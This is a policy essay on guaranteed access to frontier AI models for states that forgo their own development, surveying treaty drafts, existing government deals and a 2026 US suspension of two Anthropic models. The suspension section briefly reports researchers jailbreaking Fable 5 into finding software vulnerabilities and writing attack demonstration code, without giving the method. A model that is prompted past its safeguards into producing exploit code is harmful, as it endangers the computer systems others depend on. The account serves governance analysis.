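# Guaranteed access to frontier AI models for states that agree not to develop their own

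## What is a guarantee of access to frontier AI, and why would a state be offered one?

An access guarantee is a binding promise that a state can use frontier AI models on stated terms for a stated time. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Very few organisations can build one. The United States holds roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power, China about 15% and the European Union about 5%. Some proposals for international agreements would therefore offer access guarantees to states that agree not to develop frontier models, called recipient states. A recipient state would deal with two parties whose interests can differ: the provider, which is the company that trains and runs the model, and the home government, which has legal power over that company.

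### How a frontier model is trained, served and paid for

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, images and other data. They run it through a neural network, a web of numerical connections that the training program adjusts after each wrong prediction. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, partly by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. The finished model is stored as a very large file of numbers called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Producing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

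Running the finished model, which is called inference, costs money in a way that ordinary software does not, because every answer occupies chips for a while. Recent models occupy them for longer because they write out intermediate steps before replying. Providers measure this work in tokens, units of text that are often just part of a word. They usually charge individuals a monthly subscription and software developers by the token, with separate rates for input and output. In early 2025, a million tokens of input and a million of output together cost $18 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models.

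*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to access a model. The most familiar is an application such as ChatGPT, which people use through a web page or phone app. The second is an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model that the provider runs, so a tax office or hospital can build its own service with it. In both cases the provider keeps the weights and can cap the number of requests (a rate limit), replace the model or cut off a customer. The third way is to obtain the weights. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models without paying per token. Users must then supply their own chips and electricity, but nobody can withdraw the copy they have downloaded.

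### What the proposers offer and what they ask

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, sets out an early version of the bargain. Members of a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts, chiefly by controlling exports of AI chips and access to cloud computing. Benefit sharing would compensate states for the burdens of the other two commitments. Recipients might choose from subsidised access to deployed models, help with tailoring them to local needs, dedicated inference capacity (computing power set aside for running models), capacity-building at home, and cash.

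O'Keefe adds that the benefits on the list must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a recipient state should not be able to break the agreement and keep chips or weights that help it build what it promised not to build. This condition strongly favours offering access instead of chips or weights, because a provider can close an API on the day a recipient defects, whereas the recipient can keep using chips already delivered and weights already copied. Some benefits on O'Keefe's own list don't fully meet the condition. Cash already spent can't be recovered, engineers keep their training, and dedicated capacity is safe from seizure only if it is located outside the recipient state.

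The provider's ability to withdraw access from a state that cheats is also a risk for the recipient, because the provider can cut off a state that has kept its word. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could renege, and that a recipient that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than it was before the promise. They also warn that conditions such as restrictions on developing competing models could stop a recipient from building up its own abilities. In an access guarantee, that restriction is what the provider gets in return, so it can't be removed by better drafting and the recipient has to be compensated for it.

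Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that states or companies can share: the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to the finished systems, and the money that AI earns. They also separate three motives for sharing: economic development, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the leading states. Only the geopolitical motive naturally produces a trade, because it is the only one where the giver wants something specific in return. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, sees an opportunity to make access to US technology conditional on alignment with US national security interests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) start from the needs of poorer countries in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, but they also make the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of their three pillars, alongside redistribution and technology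 transfer.

O'Keefe would let members keep developing frontier AI under common safety rules. Other authors would ask more of members, and "forgoing development" can mean two very different deals.

The openly unequal proposal appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note whose author expects many of its specifics to be wrong. A US-led group of countries would jointly build AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work. Countries outside the group that agree to stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing". They would get cheap restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and commitments that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries outside the group would be shut out of AI-related trade. The draft treaty attached to the note offers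 less access. States in good standing may buy API access to whichever models the project has chosen to make available, but the draft doesn't say that access will be cheap. It also sets no volume of use and no limit on how old the models may be. Decisions on good standing require a two-thirds vote, and the United States holds 52% of the votes, so it could block any of them.

Under the other deal, every member would stop developing more powerful AI, including the leading states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a deal, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far beyond human ability as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or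 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Existing models would stay in use, and access to AI infrastructure would be one inducement to join. In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering members time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. Members could ban imports of AI services from states that stay out. A member that leaves would have twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

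The two drafts differ in how much a state gives up. Forethought's limit on training compute is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Forethought's draft would let a state use 250 times as much, while MIRI's would prohibit it from training DeepSeek-R1 again. The drafts also differ in what the state receives. Under Forethought's unequal deal, the frontier keeps moving, so the recipient must worry about how far the guaranteed model lags behind the best one in existence. Under MIRI's universal halt, the frontier barely moves, and negotiations would mostly be about capacity and price.

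### Why pay for a promise from a state that could not build a frontier model anyway?

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that only the United States and China can realistically reach the frontier. Middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and even their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier. If that is right, most recipient states would be agreeing not to build something they could not build anyway, and a hard-headed provider would offer very little in return.

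There are reasons to offer states something in return for abstaining. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about countries outside an agreement even when they have no frontier programme, because companies could move research there, researchers could relocate, and chips could run unmonitored. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then have a private incentive to acquire it. A state that gives up nothing by promising to abstain this year may be giving up a good deal by 2032, which is an argument for signing early and a reason to expect trouble later. Leicht also points to a commercial motive. Middle powers that find the export terms intolerable may invest heavily in national models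 instead, and the exporters would lose the sales.

### What a guarantee adds to an ordinary subscription

Any of these states can buy AI services today, and most do. Leicht objects that customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of standard API and subscription contracts, and that the companies writing the terms are young and still experimenting with their prices and products. Leicht sorts the dangers for an importing country by severity.

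The mildest risk is that the provider gouges the country by gradually raising prices or dropping the full-strength model from the next year's contract, as a software vendor might. A country can protect itself by keeping the ability to switch providers.

An exporter could also restrict supply, which Leicht compares to OPEC. Inference needs chips that the exporter could instead use for a large training run or for customers at home. Importers can't stockpile AI capability as they can oil, so a shortage would affect them immediately, and the exporter can always blame technical constraints that the contract doesn't cover. Importers can reduce this risk by buying inference from several countries and companies. Domestic data centres would reduce it more, but they are expensive.

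The most serious risk is a complete cut-off, comparable to Russia's. Leicht calls this a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporter's credibility for years. In a real case described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US commerce secretary directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Leicht thinks importers cannot remove this risk entirely, but they can keep some secure infrastructure of their own for national security work and a weaker model from a friendly country as a fallback.

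An access guarantee is valuable to the extent that it reduces these risks below those an ordinary customer faces. A guarantee that offers only a discount addresses just the mildest of them.

Sceptics reply that such guarantees are unnecessary because markets will spread AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama models hundreds of millions of times, but they answer that small charges for API access add up. Two million tokens cost $18, which was about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. That calculation uses early-2025 prices, and Dennis and colleagues note that costs per token were falling rapidly, though further falls may depend on the market staying competitive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed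 frontier by about four months on average since January. The gap on its aggregate index of capability averaged 8 points, similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a wider gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

The sceptics are largely right that markets spread access to AI, but their argument mostly does not address guarantees. Markets do not oblige anyone to keep serving a particular country during a shortage or a diplomatic quarrel, and open-weight developers have not promised to keep publishing. The sceptics' evidence does show that the recipient's outside option, meaning whatever it could use without the guarantee, is already good, so any guarantee has to offer something better.

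### Counting what a term is worth and what it costs

Simple bookkeeping lets negotiators compare terms such as a newer model and a lower price, which they could otherwise spend weeks arguing over.

**Value to the recipient** = use × gain per use over the outside option × share of time the service is available − price

**Cost to the provider** = cost of serving + revenue lost from other customers + security risk

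"Gain per use" is how much better off the user is with the guaranteed model than with the next best alternative, after allowing for what that alternative would have cost. Revenue lost is close to zero when the chips would otherwise sit idle, but in a shortage it can exceed the cost of serving. Security risk covers misuse of the model, theft of the weights, and help to a recipient that later defects. This risk is hard to express in dollars, but it is clearly larger when the state receives the weights than when it receives API access.

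A hypothetical state of 10 million people, 2 million of whom use AI on a given day at 50,000 tokens each, would use 100 billion tokens a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Fifty thousand tokens is a little under half a book. Someone asking a few questions would use much less, but someone whose software agent works through documents all afternoon could easily use more.

Suppose the state pays $9 per million tokens, the early-2025 price above for equal parts input and output. The bill is $900,000 a day, or about $330 million a year. Suppose also, for illustration, that the gain over the outside option is worth $12 per million tokens. With perfect service, the net value to the state is $300,000 a day. If the service is unavailable for a quarter of the year but the state still owes the full fee, the net value falls to zero. It also falls to zero if the service never fails but a better open-weight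 model reduces the gain from $12 to $9.

The rule can understate the harm of an outage, which favors the provider. It counts an hour without service as an hour in which the recipient gains nothing over its outside option, and so assumes that option is still available. A ministry that has rebuilt its casework around the guaranteed model and let the alternative lapse would do worse than its outside option, and this is the vulnerability Dennis and colleagues had in mind.

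The company providing access pays for the chips and loses the other customers. Much of the security risk falls on its home government and the public, who also gain when another state stays out of frontier development. A company asked to serve 100 billion tokens a day below the market price would want to know who would cover the difference.

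## What have governments obtained in the access deals signed so far?

The United States government already buys frontier models well below the market price. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, announced an agreement running from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. The agreement is a useful benchmark for every other deal because the United States, as OpenAI's home government, has more leverage over the company than any foreign state could have.

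### What OpenAI gives its home government

According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), agencies pay no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and half the standard price for usage. GSA adds that there is no minimum order or spending commitment. The discount also covers versions of ChatGPT approved under FedRAMP, the federal security scheme for cloud services. Federal, state, local and tribal bodies can all order, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible. More than a million already have ChatGPT through earlier deals, and for a million users the waived fee alone is $180 million a year. The usage discount would halve the yearly bill of the hypothetical state in the previous section, to about $165 million.

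OpenAI's offer includes GPT-6 Astra, then its leading model, and Daybreak, its restricted service for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, at half price. These bodies can also apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced vulnerability research and testing whether attacks work, but approval is not guaranteed and they pay the full commercial rate.

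Neither announcement reserves computing power for the agencies, and with "no minimum order," neither side has committed to a volume. GSA describes the discounted price as stable, but it is half of a price that OpenAI sets, with no published ceiling. The US government can perhaps accept these gaps because it has legal power over the company. A foreign state lacks that power, so it would need reserved capacity and a price ceiling in writing.

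The price history should also interest anyone offered a free trial. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce* describes an August 2025 deal under which each participating agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA now explains that the first deals let agencies try the technology before committing to a long purchase, and that paying by consumption is the logical next step as they build AI into regular operations. Half of a metered price is still a good deal, but it is much more than $1. OpenAI made this change for its own government, and a smaller customer should not expect a gentler price increase.

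### Malta's free year

Malta's deal covers its whole population. OpenAI (2026) and the Maltese government announced on 16 May 2026 that citizens who complete an AI course can use ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, free for one year. The University of Malta developed the course, and a state body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, manages distribution. The course takes about two hours and is open to residents aged 14 and over, according to the Miami Herald's *Sam Altman's bold new ChatGPT deal puts Malta ahead of U.S. citizens*. Anyone who passes can choose a Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot subscription instead.

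Neither side has disclosed what Malta pays. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) puts the retail value at roughly $130 million, or $240 a year for each of about 540,000 people. That is a generous upper limit, because younger children don't qualify and many adults will never take the course. Serving a subscriber also costs OpenAI less than the $20 monthly retail price. The Next Web sees a commercial motive too, since people who would never have bought a subscription may start paying once the free year ends. The announcement doesn't cover what happens after that year.

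The deal specifies a product, Plus, but not which model it must include. Khaleej Times (2025) described Plus in May 2025 as offering the then-latest GPT-4o model, faster responses and priority at busy times for $20 a month. The price was still $20 when Malta signed, although OpenAI had since released newer models. Maltese users therefore get upgrades without anyone negotiating them. But OpenAI decides what Plus contains, and it could move its best model to a more expensive tier without breaking any published term.

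Priority at busy times, if Plus still includes it, would be the closest thing in the deal to a promise of capacity, but it is a pretty weak one. It puts subscribers ahead of people on the free version but doesn't guarantee a set amount of use. Each new national deal also adds more people with the same priority. Malta's half a million people hardly matter to OpenAI's total load, but a country of 50 million on the same terms would matter.

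### Did every UAE resident get ChatGPT Plus?

Many reports say the United Arab Emirates made a similar but much larger deal a year before Malta. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* reported on 22 May 2025 that the country would get Plus subscriptions for its entire population. The Miami Herald repeated the claim a year later in its list of national deals, citing Fortune.

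OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, mentions neither ChatGPT Plus nor free use. OpenAI wrote that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people "the ability to access OpenAI's technology". Khaleej Times pointed to that sentence as the likely origin of the story. Five days after the Axios report, Combs (2025), in *OpenAI and UAE in talks for free ChatGPT Plus for all*, reported that the two sides were still negotiating free subscriptions. The next day, Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that the agreement did not include them and that residents would still pay $20 a month.

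On the other side, the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* attributes to OpenAI a statement that an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free throughout the UAE. OpenAI may well have told reporters more than it published. Still, it called the Maltese agreement a world first in May 2026, which would be odd if it had already given the same product to everyone in the UAE. Most likely, the parties discussed free subscriptions and journalists reported them as settled. That is easy to believe given the sums involved, since retail subscriptions at $240 a year each for a country of 10 million people would come to $2.4 billion a year.

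OpenAI and its partners, including the Abu Dhabi company G42, agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in the UAE, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. In return, the UAE invests in the US part of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. The deal follows OpenAI for Countries, the standard offer that OpenAI (2025) made to governments. It offers partner states help with data centres at home, a ChatGPT adapted to the country and a joint start-up fund, and they invest in Stargate's expansion.

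OpenAI's announcement of a one-gigawatt cluster in the UAE sets aside no share of the capacity for Emirati users. OpenAI says the cluster could serve up to half the world's population, within a radius of 2,000 miles. So the UAE has helped to pay for the cluster but has no published claim on any of its capacity in a shortage. Hosting it also carries a security risk, since The Next Web reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened the site.

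### Schools and memoranda

Several governments have settled for narrower deals. Estonia obtained ChatGPT Edu, an education version of the chatbot, for all secondary school students and teachers, the Miami Herald reports. Greece signed a partnership with OpenAI in September 2025 covering secondary schools and start-ups, and Anthropic has given teachers in Iceland access to Claude for lesson planning, according to The Next Web. These deals carry modest risk for the provider because it knows roughly how many people will use the service and what for, and a failure would not disrupt essential functions such as tax collection. For the same reasons, they are poor models for a guarantee to a whole state.

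The British government has signed very broad agreements that contain no commitments. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) cover public services, infrastructure and research on security risks. The parties "will collaborate to identify opportunities", and the memoranda list activities that this work "may include". Neither document specifies a model, a price or a volume. Both end with the same statement that the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

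The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 is similar. The parties did not intend it to have legal effect, and it gives Anthropic no preference in public procurement. The closest it comes to offering access is a statement that Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards benefiting local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure.

These documents have some value, because a year of talks with a company can lead to contracts, as it has in Britain. The government there selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for job seekers. About 2,500 staff at the Ministry of Justice received ChatGPT Enterprise. But the useful terms in those cases would have come from ordinary procurement, which any government can do without a memorandum.

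Stargate UK shows how little an announcement secures. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025), OpenAI promised that its models could run on British computing power, particularly for uses "where jurisdiction matters", a hosting term that many states would want. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing unfavourable copyright regulation and the price of British industrial electricity, which was more than four times the US rate. Both may be good business reasons, but a state that had given up its own frontier programme in exchange for the arrangement would have wanted compensation, and the memorandum from two months before the launch offers none.

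### The published terms side by side

The table covers deals for a whole population or government, so it leaves out the school programmes. "Undisclosed" means the parties have not announced such a term, though an unpublished contract may contain one. "None" means the published memorandum has no such term.

| Term | Malta | UAE | UK and Australian memoranda | US agencies, through GSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
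| Model tier | ChatGPT Plus, no model named | "ChatGPT", no tier or model named | None | ChatGPT models, with GPT-6 Astra named |
| Capacity | Undisclosed | 1 GW cluster; share for UAE users undisclosed | None | No minimum order; any reserved capacity undisclosed |
| Price | Free to the user; price to the state undisclosed | Undisclosed; the UAE also invests in US Stargate | None | No licence fee, 50% off usage |
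| Hosting | Undisclosed | Cluster in Abu Dhabi; where UAE requests run undisclosed | None | FedRAMP-authorised versions available |
| Data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | No training on business data; GSA's own AI terms apply |
| Customisation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | Undisclosed |
| Duration | 12 months per person | Undisclosed | None | 27 months |
| Remedy if service fails | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None; not legally binding | Undisclosed |

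The bottom row of the table is the worst for a prospective recipient, because no government listed has published a remedy, such as a refund, a penalty, or a right to run the model elsewhere. The underlying contracts probably contain some remedies, especially the American one, because federal procurement has many standard terms. But a state deciding whether to abandon its own frontier programme can't rely on terms it hasn't seen.

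The capacity row has nearly as little information, because the published terms give a state almost no way to estimate how much of the time the service would be available. The parties announce prices more readily than other terms, but the Maltese and Emirati figures are missing.

### What Washington offers its partners, and what it asks

These deals are all between governments and companies. The US government also runs two international initiatives that might be mistaken for an access guarantee.

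The first is the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the executive order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries (Federal Register, 2025). Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). The Commerce Department chooses which packages to designate. US officials then present those packages to potential buyers (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*).

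The American AI Exports Program gives its privileges to the sellers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains that approved groups get faster reviews of their export licences and priority for federal credit. These benefits could also help an importing country indirectly, but they give it no right to buy a particular model or to keep using one. The programme had drawn 78 applications when the window closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and the Commerce Department was reviewing them in July 2026.

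The second initiative, Pax Silica, is a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and membership had grown to 25 by August 2026. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) has 35 signatories, who "intend to work together" to, among other things, "expand access to AI compute". This is a general aspiration with no amounts or dates, and the statement doesn't mention access to models.

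Ten of the members, including India, Japan, the UAE and the United Kingdom, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to a State Department release reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree to work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. Sensitive technology includes software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national rules that keep both out of the wrong hands, and proposes five working groups.

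The November declaration also mentions access, but only in general terms. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", and they expect diversified supply chains to help countries keep access to critical technologies. The declaration asks partners to take protective measures but does not promise them access to any model. Even the duties it sets out are weak by treaty standards. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics had already called the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he defends it as the best-placed grouping available.

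In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, which tested the value of Pax Silica membership to partners. Asked about the restrictions at a Pax Silica event 13 days later, a State Department representative told The National (2026) that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition rests on that understanding. This position is coherent for an exporter, but it gives importers no reassurance about future suspensions.

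The duties could still be useful in a treaty. A recipient that polices illicit transfers and protects its data centres lowers the security risk of serving it, and could reasonably ask for something in return. Pax Silica partners currently offer this protection without being promised access.

### No government has promised not to develop

None of the published texts contains a promise by a state not to build frontier models. Several instead support AI development. The UK memorandum with OpenAI mentions strengthening British capabilities in "training, evaluating, and deploying next-generation models". OpenAI says its country programme helps governments "build sovereign AI capability", and the Pax Silica joint statement backs innovation in both open and closed models.

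Governments have offered other things in return for access. The UAE brought capital and a site, Malta brings new users who may later subscribe, and Britain brings the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of new models. No government has tried to trade a promise not to develop its own models, so these deals don't show what a provider or its home government would give for one.

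The access deals signed so far show what a state can get without agreeing to limit its own AI development. Malta, for example, got a free year of a leading product for its citizens without forgoing anything. A treaty that offered a similar subscription in exchange for a ban on frontier training would be a bad bargain for any state that could get Malta's deal, and most states could at least ask for it. To be worth accepting, the guarantee has to include something these deals lack.

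The GSA agreement already contains some of the terms a treaty would need: fixed dates, a discount that anyone can check against a commercial price, and no minimum order. A treaty could tie the recipient's price to the GSA price through a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise of terms at least as good as any comparable customer gets. OpenAI would probably resist extending its home government's discount to dozens of states, but negotiators could at least start from the published figure.

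The wording on Daybreak may be even more useful. OpenAI has committed to approving every verified government body for the Blue level, while a body can only request access to the Red level. A recipient would want the Blue commitment for any model that the provider restricts on security grounds, because a guarantee limited to unrestricted models could cover fewer models as they become more dangerous. The provider would reasonably want tight rules on who counts as verified.

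A treaty could copy Malta's choice between two suppliers, which gives users an alternative if one raises its price or withdraws. The suppliers would need to be under different governments, though. OpenAI and Microsoft are both American companies, so switching between them doesn't protect users against an order from Washington. Stargate UK's promise of local computing is also worth copying, provided that someone owes the recipient a remedy when construction stops.

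The remaining clauses would be new:

- a rule on how old the guaranteed model may be, since a product name such as "Plus" fixes nothing
- a minimum capacity that holds during a shortage
- a remedy that the recipient can use without the provider's consent
- an undertaking by the home government, which OpenAI's "close coordination" with Washington on the UAE deal does not supply
- terms for the period after the guarantee ends
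- the promise not to develop, with a definition of what it forbids and a way to verify it

The last item also needs a release clause stating whether the recipient may start training models again, and how soon, if the provider or its home government stops the service. Without this clause, a recipient could lose the model and still be bound by the ban.

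## Who can promise access, and what happens when the provider's government stops it?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners everywhere, including citizens of close allies, from using two of the most capable AI models. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it is still the best evidence of how reliable a promise of access is when the provider's government objects.

### Eighteen days in June

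Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations it trusts to use the model to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a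 former White House AI official, who says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. Anthropic describes the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

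The loss of access immediately affected foreign governments and utilities. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water, had been scanning their systems with Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union spent weeks negotiating for access, received an offer in early June and lost it days later.

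The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, three days after the order. Over dinner, several delegations asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (Rose, Rinke and Payne) cites a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies. President Macron of France said he expected progress within weeks. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reports that he also argued nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. But the talks were exploratory, and the summit ended without an agreement.

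Washington restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a selected group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

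### Trusted partners, and a dispute with Britain

The phrase "trusted partner" has survived, but it now refers mainly to a benefit for companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a programme of that name that lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can, and reports confusion over membership. The White House does not plan to publish its wider framework for reviewing models before release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Allies can't plan around the framework without seeing its rules. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

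Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they’re American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The two companies' memoranda with the British government did not prevent this because neither is binding.

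Seventeen days later the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain got the old arrangement back, but it still depends on the goodwill of two companies and a government that has already changed its position once.

### A contract gives way to an order

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive and obeyed it the same evening. A contract with a foreign ministry would not have changed that, because no company can lawfully promise to break its own country's law. Commercial contracts also usually excuse a supplier when a government order makes delivery illegal, so the customer loses the service and often has no claim for damages.

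The September request was different because, as far as the published accounts show, it made nothing illegal. If a binding contract had required Anthropic to give Britain early access, withholding the model would have been an ordinary breach. A contract therefore has an advantage over a memorandum, though perhaps a short-lived one. As RUSI observes, a government can also compel what a company offers voluntarily, so Washington could have replaced the request with an order.

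It is unclear whether the June order was lawful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners.

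Export controls may not cover remote access to a model, because someone who sends a prompt to an American server never receives the model's weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. The department could argue that a rival can train its own model on enough of the replies, a technique called distillation. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, so Congress may settle the matter in the government's favour.

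One customer, the legal technology company Legion, which has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A recipient state might win a similar case, but it would probably have no access to the model while the case was pending.

### Why a home government wants to keep the switch

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If testers discover a hole in the safeguards after release, millions of people can already reach the model, and closing the service is the quickest way to stop misuse. Officials may also be acting on intelligence they can't put in a letter. Even a delay can be useful, because a tool for finding flaws is most dangerous before defenders have patched them. The White House wanted American systems secured before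 partners received new models.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so under a statute that sets a fair and transparent process.

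The evidence for this order looks thin. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order also harmed security by taking a defensive tool away from close allies that were already using it.

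A guarantee that removed the home government's power to stop access would be unsafe, and no home government would sign it. The recipient state can reasonably ask for limits on when officials may use that power and for compensation when they do.

### What each promiser can deliver

| Who promises | What the promise can bind | What the recipient could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its own service, prices and response to informal requests | Refunds or damages, unless a government order excuses the company |
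| The home government | Its export licensing and its orders to the company | Little in its own courts unless a statute creates a right; arbitration if it consents |
| Several governments, by treaty | Each member's own export rules, plus shared duties such as replacing lost service | Arbitration if members consent; trade retaliation; release from the ban on development |

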